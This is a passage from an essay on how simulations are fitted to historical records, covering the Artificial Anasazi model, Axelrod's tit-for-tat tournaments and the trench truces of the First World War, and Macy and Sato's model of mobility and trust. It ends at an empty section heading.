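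The model failed to reproduce the valley's complete abandonment soon after 1300, as some simulated households stayed. According to Science News' *Could the Anasazi have stayed?*, George Gumerman, an archaeologist who helped build the model, said that the northern part of the valley could have supported between a quarter and a third of the pre-drought population. Axtell and colleagues concluded that social "push" or "pull" factors must have led the remaining people to leave. They also suggested that disease might have reduced the population further, or that too few people remained to keep up their institutions.

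This failure is more informative than the close fit. Even with the best settings of eight parameters, people remained in the simulated valley, so the model is probably missing something, although the problem could be an error in the reconstructed yields rather than a missing social cause.

### What the land alone could support

A natural baseline for the model is the valley's carrying capacity, which is the number of hectares that would yield enough maize for one household in a given year. Calculating it requires the yields but none of the rules for how households store maize, move, split or die. Janssen found that the model's fit to the population record depends on two parameters that adjust this carrying capacity. The agents' behaviour "contributes only a modest improvement" over setting the population equal to the carrying capacity.

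The two parameters are the average harvest and the harvest variation. In the rebuilt model, the basic yield of a hectare is

yield = y × q × H,

where y is the standard yield for that type of land and that year's wetness, q is the quality of the particular hectare, and H is a multiplier that scales every harvest in the valley. The original settings were H = 1 and a harvest variation of 0.1. The best fit had H = 0.56 and a variation of 0.4.

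The effect of this change can be worked out from the standard yields in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation equal to the harvest variation. The share of hectares in the northern and middle valley that could feed a household is then:

| Year | Standard yield (kg) | Original settings | Lower harvest only | Lower harvest and more variation |
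|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe drought | 617 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Dry | 719 | 13% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 821 | 60% | 0% | 3% |
| Wet | 988 | 97% | 0% | 13% |
| Very wet | 1,153 | 99.9% | 0.8% | 28% |

With the original settings, most of this land can feed a household in an ordinary year, which helps to explain why the early version had too many people. Lowering the harvest alone leaves almost no usable land. Adding variation creates a few very good plots, enough to feed a small population. The two parameters can therefore set the simulated population's size almost independently of how the households behave.

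The carrying capacity calculation also fits best at nearly the same values, with a multiplier of 0.54 or 0.56, depending on the measure of error, and a variation of 0.4. If household behaviour had much effect on the curve, removing the households would probably have changed the best values.

Forrest Stonedahl later calibrated the model with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines the best sets of values. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* (Gunaratne and Garibay, 2020) reports ranges centred on Stonedahl's results, and the last column below is derived from those ranges. The column for Axtell and colleagues gives one of their best averages over 15 runs.

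| Setting | Original | Axtell and colleagues | Janssen | Stonedahl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest multiplier | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Harvest variation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Maize per person (kg a year) | 160 | 160 | 160 | 185 |
| Age at death | 30 | 30–36 | 38 | 40–50 |
| Age when splitting ends | 30 | 30–32 | 34 | 29–34 |
| Yearly chance of splitting | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.17–0.20 |

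All three calibrations cut the harvest by more than a third and raised its variation about fourfold. Stonedahl's harvest multiplier is the highest of the three, but his simulated people also eat more. If they ate 160 kilograms each, the equivalent multiplier would be about 0.55, almost the same as Janssen's. The fit seems to depend on how many households the land can feed, and it provides little information about the harvest or the diet separately.

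The calibrations differ much more in their household settings. In Stonedahl's version, households live at least ten years longer than in the original and split more often. Axtell and colleagues describe differences between agents as crucial to the model's accuracy, but in their best average fit every household has the same chance of splitting, and Janssen's fit uses a single value for each household setting.

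The tuned harvest multiplier of 0.6 may have some outside support. Axtell and colleagues assumed that households could use only 64 percent of the potential yield because of fallow land, pests and the need to keep seed. The multiplier would be reasonable if it represents those losses, but harder to justify if it is applied in addition to them. They give no comparable reason for the fourfold increase in variation.

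The two parameters can change the size of the simulated population and how strongly it responds to the weather, but not when droughts occur. The timing of the simulated rise and fall comes mainly from the climate record, and its agreement with the ruins supports the view that maize yields limited the population for much of this period. That conclusion depends little on the simulated households. It also rests on one long rise and fall in one valley, which is much less evidence than 550 yearly comparisons might suggest.

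### Opposite rules with similar results

Gunaratne and Garibay tested the household rules more directly. They replaced the rule that a household moves to the nearest suitable plot with rules that a program assembled from nine considerations, including soil quality, last year's yield, distance and the presence of neighbours. The program kept the rules whose simulated populations best matched the record, combined and altered them, and tested the new rules. They ran this search 20 times, each for 100 generations of 50 rules.

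The best error score previously reported from tuning the original model's parameters was 733.6, where lower is better. In 15 of the 20 searches, the best new rule had a lower error. Choosing the best soil scored 706, choosing the previous year's highest yield 714, and moving to a different zone 715. Even moving as far as possible from the failed plot, the opposite of the original rule, scored 728. The best score was 687, for a rule that combined six considerations.

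Gunaratne and Garibay go too far in concluding that their results "falsify" the assumption that closeness alone decided where people farmed. The best rule improved the score by only about 6 percent after a search through as many as 100,000 candidates, counting repeats, all scored against the same record. In a further comparison, three rules based on soil quality did significantly better than the original over 100 runs each, with the other parameters varied slightly. This makes it less likely that the rules succeeded because of a lucky parameter setting, but the comparison still used the same historical record.

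Gunaratne and Garibay also note that their preferred rules agree with archaeological evidence that people in the region formed organized communities and sought out good farmland. This evidence comes from outside the model, but it had also guided their choice of considerations to test. They did not test their rules against the settlement maps, which might distinguish the rules better because households that move to the nearest plot should leave a different pattern from households that move to the farthest.

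### Whether the model explains the valley's history

Axtell and colleagues wrote that their environmental account "goes a long way toward explaining this history". Grüne-Yanoff disagrees in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*. A simulation of a car crash can explain a broken windscreen because it applies well-confirmed laws of mechanics to measured parts of a real car. The household rules lack such support because nobody can observe the valley's former inhabitants, and studies of later farming peoples may not apply to them, since small-scale societies differ widely in how they share and cooperate. Experiments would face a further problem, because the model uses the same rules for settlers in an empty valley, a crowded population and a society in collapse.

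Axtell and Epstein could reply that they offer a possible explanation. Grüne-Yanoff answers that a possible explanation is useful when there are only two or three. If a model can generate thousands of possible histories, finding another one brings researchers little closer to the real one.

Grüne-Yanoff based this argument partly on a mistaken claim that Axtell and colleagues had obtained similar results with individual people in place of households. They had only proposed trying this. Warren (2018), in *Simulating Prehistoric Population Dynamics and Adaptive Behavioral Responses to the Environment*, later built such a model and found that more realistic births, deaths and customs could produce population patterns that deviated from the archaeological record, so not every plausible change preserves the fit. But the many farming rules that Gunaratne and Garibay found give the argument better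 support than it had when Grüne-Yanoff made it.

Grüne-Yanoff allows that such models can also show what the parts of a system would have to do to produce the behaviour of the whole. For example, climate modellers once stabilized a simulated atmosphere by falsely assuming that its kinetic energy never turns into heat. This showed that something in the real atmosphere must have the same effect, though it did not identify the real cause. By this standard, the Artificial Anasazi model indicates that something made the last households leave. It would offer a possible analysis of the abandonment only if its builders added a simple rule that made them leave and the simulation then worked.

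Defenders of the model put more value on showing that a mechanism is sufficient. Even a candidate explanation, in Epstein's sense, is useful if people had doubted that such simple rules could produce the pattern. Gunaratne and Garibay accept that the original model is only one candidate, but see this as an advantage because researchers can use it to compare many other candidates.

The defence is reasonable, but Janssen's result limits its force here. Showing that a set of household rules can reproduce the population curve is less impressive if the land's carrying capacity would produce nearly the same curve without them. The model is more useful for testing the claim that the environment alone emptied the valley, and its results count against that claim.

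A good fit to the past cannot directly test the further claim that some people could have stayed, because none did. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that a model needs plausible mechanisms to be used for such questions. Here the important mechanism is the link between weather, soil and maize. A researcher could accept the estimate of how many people the valley could feed while doubting every rule about how households chose their fields, but would still need independent evidence for the two tuned harvest parameters.

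### A test in a second valley

An independent test would run the model with another area's yields, keep the settings that fit Long House Valley unchanged, and compare the results with the new area's ruins. The baseline would be the new area's carrying capacity, calculated with the same harvest parameters. If the full model did clearly better than this baseline, that would be evidence for its household rules. If both failed, it would probably be because the two harvest parameters reflected something peculiar to Long House Valley.

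Black Mesa, the upland next to Long House Valley, would be a good place to test the model. Archaeologists have studied it extensively, and its inhabitants left around 1150, about 150 years before the valley emptied. A model tuned only to the valley would have to use the differences in land and climate to reproduce this earlier departure. A stronger test would be to run the model for an area that archaeologists had not yet surveyed and record the predicted number of households before they surveyed it.

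Warren came closest to such a test by adding Black Mesa to the version that simulates individual people and letting them migrate between the two areas. But Warren also rebuilt the rules for births, deaths and migration and searched for new best-fitting values, so this work extended the model rather than testing it with unchanged parameters. Gunaratne and Garibay suggested trying their farming rules on other Pueblo communities by adding the rules to the model of the Village Ecodynamics Project, a separate effort to simulate the region's early farmers, but left this for later work.

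## Tit for tat and the truces of the First World War trenches

The builders of Artificial Anasazi fitted it to history by searching for the best parameter values. A researcher can also fit a model to history without changing any number, by deciding afterwards who the players were, what choices they had and what each outcome was worth to them. In the best-known example, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod used a result about computer programs to explain why enemy soldiers in the First World War often avoided killing one another.

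### Two computer tournaments

In 1979, Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each of the 14 entries played 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 in a match, and two that always defected would each score 200.

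The peace researcher Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit for tat, which was also the simplest entry. It cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did on the previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, against 500 for the runner-up. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent does. It won on total points by getting many opponents to cooperate.

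*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full scores. Eight entries, including tit for tat, were never the first to defect, and they scored close to 600 against one another. Their ranking depended largely on how they did against two of the other programs. Against one of these, Downing, tit for tat scored 597 and the third-placed program scored 158.

Axelrod concluded that a program does better if it is not the first to defect and if it forgives the other player once that player cooperates again. He then sent this analysis to potential entrants and held a second tournament with the same payoffs and 63 programs, including the random one. The matches varied in length, and entrants did not know how long each would last, so they could not plan to defect on the last move. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod also learned from the new scores, unexpectedly, that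 a program does better if it responds promptly to a defection.

### What the second tournament tested

Axelrod drew his lessons about niceness and forgiveness from the first tournament's scores, so those scores could not test them. The second tournament was a much better test. Rapoport entered tit for tat again without knowing which programs it would meet, and the other entrants knew it was the rule to beat. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have done substantially better than tit for tat against the original entries. The second tournament was close to a test of a prediction made in advance, but Axelrod did not record a forecast. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), he says he was "taken aback" when tit for tat won again.

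These lessons had influenced the new opponents, however. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code for the 63 programs running again and found that the programs cooperated on 75 percent of moves. They argue that many entrants had designed programs to resemble tit for tat or to cooperate with rules like it. Because some programs make random choices, the winner can vary between runs, so they ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat, Axelrod's original winner, won 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate rule by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent.

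Axelrod's two tournaments show which rules score well against certain other rules, not how people behave. He chose programs over people because volunteers in laboratory experiments did not follow a consistent strategy and sometimes changed their play out of boredom. The tournaments do not establish whether soldiers followed such a rule, or whether they were even playing this game.

### Truces on the Western Front

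*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) draws on a history by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Between major battles, many opposing units followed what soldiers called "live and let live". They left each other's ration parties alone and often aimed to miss. Some gunners shelled the same spot at the same time every day so that the enemy could keep clear. Commanders punished open truces, so most later truces were tacit.

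Axelrod argues that the truces arose because trench warfare kept the same small units facing each other for long periods, so each side could respond in kind to restraint or attack. Units rarely have that opportunity in more mobile wars.

The explanation works only if the soldiers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Axelrod argued in a single paragraph. He treated small units as the players, typically battalions of about a thousand men, which could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Weakening the enemy would help a battalion survive if its commanders later ordered a major battle, so in the short run shooting to kill was better whatever the enemy did. But both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. These preferences give the required order of payoffs, T > R > P > S. Axelrod inferred the preferences from the general situation rather than measuring them, and he already knew that truces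 had occurred.

The statistician Andrew Gelman drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. His *Methodology as ideology* (2008) argues that the soldiers were generally not in a Prisoner's Dilemma and that they cooperated because it immediately reduced their own risk. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), he writes that a soldier who fires reveals his position and may draw return fire. If soldiers had no short-term reason to fire, their restraint needs no special explanation, and the puzzle is why they fought at all. Gelman answers in a post on Good Authority that commanders "had to manipulate the situation" to make them shoot. In the same post, he credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same criticism of Axelrod in 1986.

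### Two payoff tables with the same outcome

Some invented numbers make the disagreement precise. Suppose a quiet day is worth 0 to each side and coming under fire costs 3. Firing weakens the enemy, which is a benefit, but also exposes whoever fires. If the benefit is 2 and the exposure costs 1, firing brings a net gain of 1, and the payoffs have the order that Axelrod proposed:

| Axelrod's account | Enemy holds fire | Enemy fires |
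|---|---|---|
| **Unit holds fire** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **Unit fires** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the benefit is 1 and the exposure costs 2, firing brings a net loss of 1, as in Gelman's account:

| Gelman's account | Enemy holds fire | Enemy fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit holds fire** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Unit fires** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, two units that meet only once will both fire. But suppose both play tit for tat, and each day there is a chance w that they will face each other again the next day. A unit that fires once gains 1 today and loses 3 tomorrow, when the enemy retaliates. Restraint is better if

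3w > 1,

or if the chance of another day is above one in three. The threshold is the same for a unit that keeps firing. Battalions changed places about every eight days, which makes the chance roughly seven in eight, and departing troops often explained the local understanding to their replacements. A truce can therefore last.

Under Gelman's payoffs, a unit does one point better by holding fire, whatever the enemy does, so a truce begins on the first day even if the units will never meet again.

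The two accounts therefore differ over whether firing brought a net gain or a net loss, and nobody measured which. The answer may depend on whether the player is the battalion or the individual soldier. A shot that weakens the enemy helps the whole battalion in a later battle, but the danger falls mainly on the soldier who fires it. Firing could then be a net gain for the battalion but a net loss for the soldier, much as a gift in the public goods game benefits the group at the giver's expense.

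Commanders could also change the payoffs. If officers imposed a penalty of 2 on a unit for holding fire, every payoff in Gelman's account would be 2 less than the corresponding payoff in Axelrod's. Soldiers with no reason of their own to shoot would then be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Whether the evidence separates the two accounts

Axelrod's best evidence is about retaliation. One British officer wrote that the Germans sent back three rifle grenades for every one they received. Another soldier observed that it would be easy to shell the road crowded with ration wagons behind the enemy's trenches, but that the enemy would then stop British rations too. Gelman's payoffs in their simplest form cannot explain such retaliation, because a unit would lose by firing back. Shelling a distant road also exposed the gunners to much less danger than firing a rifle from a trench, so immediate risk does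 not explain their restraint well.

This evidence suggests that for some weapons, only the fear of reprisals made restraint worthwhile. It does not show whether firing was attractive because it weakened the enemy, as Axelrod assumed, or because officers approved of it. It also applies less to riflemen, for whom Gelman's argument is stronger.

Both accounts can explain why the truces ended, so the ending does not favor either one. Axelrod attributes it to raids, in which headquarters ordered between ten and two hundred men to attack an enemy trench. Units could not fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof. In Axelrod's account, raids ended the truces by taking away the units' freedom to reciprocate, while Gelman treats them as a way for commanders to make soldiers act against their own interests. In the example, a penalty of more than 4 for refusing to attack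 would make attacking the better choice even if the units were certain to meet again.

Short encounters would better test Axelrod's and Gelman's accounts. In the comments on Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010), one reader objected that soldiers who met only once would have gained by shooting. The reply was that individual soldiers would still have had no incentive to risk their lives. Axelrod notes that the war's mobile opening phase was very bloody and that truces appeared as the lines settled. This fits his account, but it also fits Gelman's, because commanders could order and observe large attacks. A cleaner test would look at battalions that were leaving a sector without briefing their replacements. Axelrod's payoffs imply that these battalions would fire more in their last days there, whereas Gelman's imply no change.

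Neither account explains why truces were absent from most of the front. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, cite Ashworth's estimate that they existed about a quarter of the time. Gelman's payoffs imply quiet wherever commanders did not intervene. Axelrod's payoffs allow either truces or constant fighting, because if both units always fire, neither gains by stopping alone. The discovery of some truces therefore gives his account little support. Ashworth's explanation relies on differences between units, since truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite ones.

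### Fitting the game to the war

Axelrod had already run the tournaments when he came across a review of Ashworth's book, so he did not design tit for tat to match the trenches. In this respect his case is better than one in which a model builder tunes the rules to the historical record. But he knew about the truces when he chose the players, options and payoffs for the trench game, and a different choice of any of these could have produced a different game. This is a form of back-fitting, even though it involves no adjustable parameters.

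Axelrod was also free to choose which historical case to explain. He writes in his memoir that he "picked" this one "out of a huge number of possible historical events", intended it as an illustration, and did not expect it to convince anyone. Many readers nevertheless took it as compelling evidence. He had encouraged this reading in his 1984 book, where he said his main goal for the case was to explain how the truces began, lasted and broke down, and why they were characteristic of this war and few others.

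Tit for tat did not fit some details of the truces. Retaliation was often heavier than the strategy requires, and soldiers came to see the truces as moral obligations and to fire in ritual ways. Axelrod presents the ethics and rituals as additions to the theory, while Northcott and Alexandrova count them as failures. They argue that the game explains nothing that Ashworth had not already explained better, and that it is not a useful guide to research. The last claim goes too far, because writing out the payoffs shows which comparisons, such as rifles with artillery, would help to settle the dispute.

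Axelrod's memoir also cites evidence from many cases rather than one chosen example. Paul Huth examined 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate military threat, and found that matching the attacker's moves raised the probability of success by 33 percent. This finding supports reciprocity as a policy, but it does not test a simulation. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, concludes that simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had produced practically no successful empirical applications in more than 30 years.

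### Later tournaments

Later work has made tit for tat look less exceptional even among computer programs. Rapoport and colleagues divided the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups, whose winners met in a final. Across all possible groupings, tit for tat won only 11 percent of the time, while the original runner-up won 30 percent. But the margins were tiny. In a contest limited to the eight programs that were never the first to defect, the winner finished four points ahead of tit for tat, out of nearly 4,800. The ranking therefore depends on the format, and the result is not evidence that tit for tat plays badly.

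Mistakes are a more serious problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a move instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Axelrod calls this the most important criticism of his work. He and Wu Jianzhong reran the second tournament with occasional misunderstandings and found that a more generous version of tit for tat, which let 10 percent of defections go unpunished, did well.

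When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves at random among the original 63 programs, tit for tat fell out of the top ten. They also ran a tournament of 272 programs with no moves reversed, and programs that researchers had trained by automated search took most of the top places. These programs cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. When just one new program joined the original 63, tit for tat still won in about 85 percent of cases.

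The work on mistakes makes the trench evidence harder to explain. Shells often went astray, so a good strategy should have answered an attack with slightly less force, as Axelrod recommended in 1984. But the soldiers he quotes describe retaliating three for one. If both sides had done this strictly, one grenade would have led to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod suggests that the side that started an exchange often chose not to escalate, and that many shots missed. Soldiers could also apologize, which no program in the tournaments could do. After one unexpected salvo, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologized, and blamed the Prussian artillery.

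## A simulation of trust in the United States and Japan

Axelrod decided which game the soldiers had been playing after he knew how they behaved, and nobody can rerun his reasoning with different choices. A simulation of trust published in 2002 makes such choices easier to examine. Other researchers rebuilt the program, failed to reproduce one of its main results, and traced the failure to an assumption in the code that the paper did not mention.

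### A difference between two countries

Surveys and laboratory studies have found that Americans are more likely than Japanese to trust strangers, although many people think of Japan as a close-knit society with high levels of trust. The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi did much to establish this. In a survey he published with Midori Yamagishi in 1994, Americans scored higher on general trust, meaning trust in other people at large.

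Yamagishi explained the difference by two costs. People who deal only with partners they know are fairly safe from cheats but miss better offers elsewhere, which is an opportunity cost. People who deal with strangers have more offers to choose from but run a greater risk of being cheated, which he counted as a transaction cost. In his account, stable networks in Japan keep people honest because a bad reputation is damaging, so people get little practice judging outsiders. Americans rely more on what he called social intelligence, which includes the ability to tell who deserves trust.

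The sociologists Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato took the finding as given. They later said they had wondered why the Japanese do not acquire the same ability, and suspected the reason was mobility. People might learn to judge strangers in their own neighbourhood, but only if newcomers sometimes arrive there.

### How the model works

The model has 1,000 agents in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, set out its payoffs, and Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, clarified several of its rules. Each agent has a probability of cooperating, a probability of seeking partners in the open market instead of its neighbourhood, and a probability of judging partners by signs of character instead of familiarity. A round runs roughly as follows:

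1. Some agents move to a new neighbourhood and become newcomers there. The mobility rate, from 0 to 1, sets how many.
2. Each agent chooses the neighbourhood or the market, and the program pairs it at random with another agent from the same pool.
3. Each agent decides whether to cooperate or cheat, and gives off a signal. The signal is reliable if the agent nearly always cooperates or nearly always cheats. If the agent does each about half the time, the signal is no better than a coin toss.
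4. Each agent decides whether to trust its partner. An agent that judges by character trusts a partner whose signal looks honest. An agent that judges by familiarity trusts established neighbours but not newcomers. If either agent distrusts the other, they do not trade.
5. The agents collect their payoffs and adjust their probabilities. They also imitate neighbours who have earned more in total.

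The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player can walk away. The table shows what an agent earns if the two trade:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.7 − O | −0.5 |
| Agent cheats | 1.0 − O | −0.2 |

If two agents do not trade, each gets −0.2. An agent that spots a cheat and refuses to trade therefore loses 0.3 less than one that cooperates and is cheated. O is the opportunity cost, which shrinks as the pool of possible partners grows. In a market of 800 agents, O is about 0.2, so two cooperators earn 0.5 each. If all 1,000 agents take part, O is zero.

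Agents become more likely to repeat choices that paid off and less likely to repeat those that did not. After a loss, the rule is

new probability = old probability × (1 + learning rate × payoff).

Macy and Sato set the learning rate to 1.0, its upper limit. Suppose an agent enters the market half the time and a partner cheats it there. Its payoff is −0.5, so its probability of entering falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.5, the probability would fall only to 0.375.

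### The result and the warning

Macy and Sato tested each mobility rate with ten neighbourhood sizes. They ran each combination 20 times, for 2,000 rounds per run. They reported that agents with low mobility rarely met strangers and trusted only their neighbours. With moderate mobility, agents learned to read the signals and took up better offers in the market. With too much mobility, so few agents were trustworthy that reading signals was no longer worth the effort. If every agent moves in every round, a neighbourhood is hardly different from the market, and cooperation has no stable place to develop.

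Macy and Sato concluded that higher mobility might explain why Americans are more trusting. They also wrote that the harmful effect of excessive mobility should "raise a warning flag for the U.S.", because advances in telecommunications could weaken the lasting relationships that trust depends on.

The warning was much stronger than the result justified. As the mobility rate increased in the 2002 model, trust first declined slightly, began to rise above a rate of 0.1, and turned downward again only at 0.9, when nine agents in ten moved in every round.

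The result also gave only weak support to the mobility explanation. The model had to reproduce only one known fact, that trust is higher in one country than in the other, and any model in which trust rises with mobility would do that. Explanations that do not involve mobility also fit. For example, Will and Hegselmann mention a lecture of 1763 in which Adam Smith ranked the Dutch as more faithful to their word than the English, and the English as more faithful than the Scots. Smith attributed this to the amount of trade each nation did, since people who trade a lot learn that cheating is against their interest.

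### Rebuilding the model from its description

Oliver Will and Rainer Hegselmann tried to rebuild the model from the published text. They had to decide several details that the text left out, such as whether newcomers trust their new neighbours and whether cheats can fake an honest signal. In their version, moderate mobility again raised trust in strangers, but trust did not collapse when the mobility rate reached 1. They emphasized that they therefore could not reproduce the evidence for the warning to American society.

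Will and Hegselmann also objected to the learning rule. An agent that cooperates only 1 percent of the time and meets another cheat gets −0.2, which raises its chance of cooperating next time to about 21 percent. They found this implausible and argued that it prevents cooperation and the market from ever falling close to zero. Macy and Sato answered that agents get a new partner in each round, that real people do try cooperation after bad experiences, and that the market can stay almost empty if everyone trades locally. They added that the behavioural rules were the same at every level of mobility, so they could not have caused mobility's effects.

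That last argument is incomplete, because a rule that never varies can still determine whether mobility has any effect, as the learning rate later turned out to do.

Macy and Sato replied that Will and Hegselmann's result, in which trust did not collapse, supported their explanation better than their own result had, because the explanation required only that trust rise with mobility. They described their simulations as "existence proofs" showing how mobility could account for the difference between the countries under specified conditions, and said that other settings did not always produce the rise or fall in trust.

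In *Remark on a Reply*, Will and Hegselmann (2008) objected that the 2002 paper's central claim had included both the rise and the fall, and that Macy and Sato had not explained why the fall failed to appear. The objection is fair, because if the theory is supported whether or not a collapse occurs at high mobility, that part of the simulation does not test it. However, Macy and Sato repeated that a simulation can only suggest hypotheses, which is consistent with the 2002 paper, where they had assigned the burden of proof to empirical research.

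The reply had one very useful consequence. Macy and Sato released their source code, which allowed Will to look for the cause.

### An assumption in the code

Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, wrote a new version based on the code instead of the article. It used the original parameters and the same random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance events), and its results were close to those of 2002, so Will had probably found all the assumptions that mattered.

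One of them was not mentioned in the article. Agents that had just moved did not adjust their probability of entering the market until they had spent at least one full round in their new neighbourhood. Will also found a note in the code to remove this distinction, which suggests that somebody had planned to do so. When he removed it, mobility no longer had any effect on trust in strangers.

A one-round delay could matter so much because it limits how many agents can learn about the market. If each agent moves with probability m, only a share 1 − m can learn about it in a given round, which is 80 percent at a mobility rate of 0.2, 10 percent at 0.9 and none at 1. The market starts almost empty and would stay that way if agents never learned to enter it. The delay alone may therefore have produced the collapse at the highest mobility rates, without any loss of trustworthiness. It does not so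 easily explain the rise at moderate rates, which also disappeared when Will removed the delay.

The rise had appeared in Will and Hegselmann's first replication, although that version had no delay either. Will attributed most of the difference to two guesses they had made about learning. They had let agents imitate newcomers, and had assumed that an agent with a partner was as likely to learn from its own payoff as from a neighbour's success. Both guesses were reasonable readings of the article. Will noted that the model was highly sensitive to small changes in how agents learn.

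### A slower learning rate

In 2010, Macy and Sato accepted the correction and said they would now use Will's version in the paper. But they pointed out that he had left the learning rate at 1.0. They lowered it to 0.5, the midpoint of its range, kept their other parameters, and increased the number of runs from 20 to 100. Trust in strangers then nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, and fell as mobility rose further.

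| Version | When newcomers learn about the market | Learning rate | Runs per setting | Effect of more mobility on trust in strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macy and Sato, 2002 | After a full round | 1.0 | 20 | Slight fall up to 0.1, then a rise, with a reversal at 0.9 |
| Will and Hegselmann, 2008 | At once | 1.0 | 20 | Rise at moderate rates, no collapse at 1 |
| Will, 2009 | At once | 1.0 | 20 | None |
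| Macy and Sato, 2010 | At once | 0.5 | 100 | Near doubling from 0 to 0.2, then a fall |

According to Macy and Sato, the learning rate matters because agents that learn very quickly settle into trusting and cooperating before they have found a good rule for judging strangers. They then do badly in the market and retreat to their neighbourhoods. Agents that learn more slowly have time to learn how to judge strangers.

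Macy and Sato presented the lower learning rate as compensation for removing the delay. This makes some sense, since the delay had slowed learning. But halving the rate does more than restore the old speed, because it affects everything that every agent learns, while the delay affected only what newcomers learned about the market. The lower rate changes how agents behave even in a population where nobody moves, to which the delay never applied.

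### How much support remains

Macy and Sato changed the learning rate after they knew that the corrected model gave no effect at the old rate. A fit that depends on this kind of free choice is weak evidence. They reported only one new value, which does not show whether the effect holds across most learning rates or only near 0.5.

Several things count in their favour. They stated openly what they had changed, they chose the midpoint rather than an unusual value such as 0.37, and they gave a reason why speed should matter. Will's result also depended on a single learning rate. Nobody had measured how fast people learn in such situations, and there is no more reason to think an extreme value of 1.0 is realistic than 0.5. Will's result therefore does not refute the mobility explanation.

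The existence proof therefore still holds, because mobility raises trust in a version of the model without the apparent programming error. But it provides little evidence that mobility made Americans more trusting than Japanese. That would require showing that people learn at a speed at which the effect occurs, and that the two countries lie on the rising part of the curve.

Macy and Sato argued that the new curve was more realistic than the old one because mobility was below 0.3 in every country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. The new curve's turning point, 0.2, is within that range, while the old curve's, 0.9, is far above it. But the rates are not directly comparable, because national mobility is measured over a period such as a year and the model's is measured per round, in which each agent has a single exchange. If a round stands for a year, each agent trades at most once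 a year and a run lasts two thousand years. If a round stands for a week, an annual rate of 0.2 becomes about 0.004 per round. If trust rose evenly between 0 and 0.2, a rate of 0.004 would produce only about 2 percent of that rise.

A turning point at 0.2 also makes the explanation harder to test with national data. The model would imply more trust in America than in Japan if Japan's rate were 0.1 and America's 0.2, but less if Japan's were 0.2 and America's 0.29. Someone who already knows which country is more trusting could choose the time scale that gives the right answer.

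### A prediction that would have tested the model

Macy and Sato's own contribution was the claim that people learn to judge strangers by meeting newcomers, and that this learning breaks down when too many people move. Predicting that Americans would trust strangers more than Japanese do could not have tested their simulation, because Yamagishi had already found this difference and his theory implies it without a simulation.

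A laboratory experiment could test this. Researchers could divide volunteers into small groups and, depending on the condition, move 0, 20 or 60 percent of them to another group after each exchange. Participants would choose between partners in their own group and strangers from a common pool, with payoffs like those in the model. Before the experiment, the researchers would estimate the learning rate from a separate set of volunteers, run the model with that rate, and publish its predictions. If the rate were near 0.5, the model would predict the most trust in strangers at 20 percent, along with a growing ability to identify cheats.

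The 60 percent condition matters most. If people simply become used to strangers by meeting them, trust should be highest in that condition, but the 2010 version of the model implies that it should be lower than at 20 percent. Even a result that supported the model would apply only to a few hours in a laboratory.

Macy and Sato could also have tested their understanding of their model without volunteers, by writing down where they expected the effect to appear before running Will's corrected program with other learning rates. That understanding was in doubt after Will found that an unreported delay had been responsible for the original results.

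### An experiment in both countries

Macy and Yamagishi had by then worked together on an experiment with real people. In *Culture, Identity, and Structure in Social Exchange*, Kuwabara, Willer and colleagues (2007) had Japanese and American participants play a variation of the trust game with one another over the Web in real time. In some sessions everyone could see each player's nationality, and in others nobody could.

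The results gave the most support to Yamagishi's structural theory, which predicts that Japanese people will form longer-lasting exchange relationships than Americans. They gave less support to the idea that the two cultures differ in trust and trustworthiness as such, or that people favour partners of their own nationality.

This is better evidence for Yamagishi's theory than another fit to the original surveys would be, but it bears only indirectly on the simulation. One would expect people used to a society with little movement to form lasting relationships, which agrees with the starting point of Macy and Sato's argument. But Kuwabara and colleagues compared nationalities and whether players could see them, not levels of mobility, so a difference between Japanese and American players could come from mobility or from any other difference between the two countries. The experiment also could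 not show whether trust falls when mobility is very high.

### Later surveys of mobility and trust

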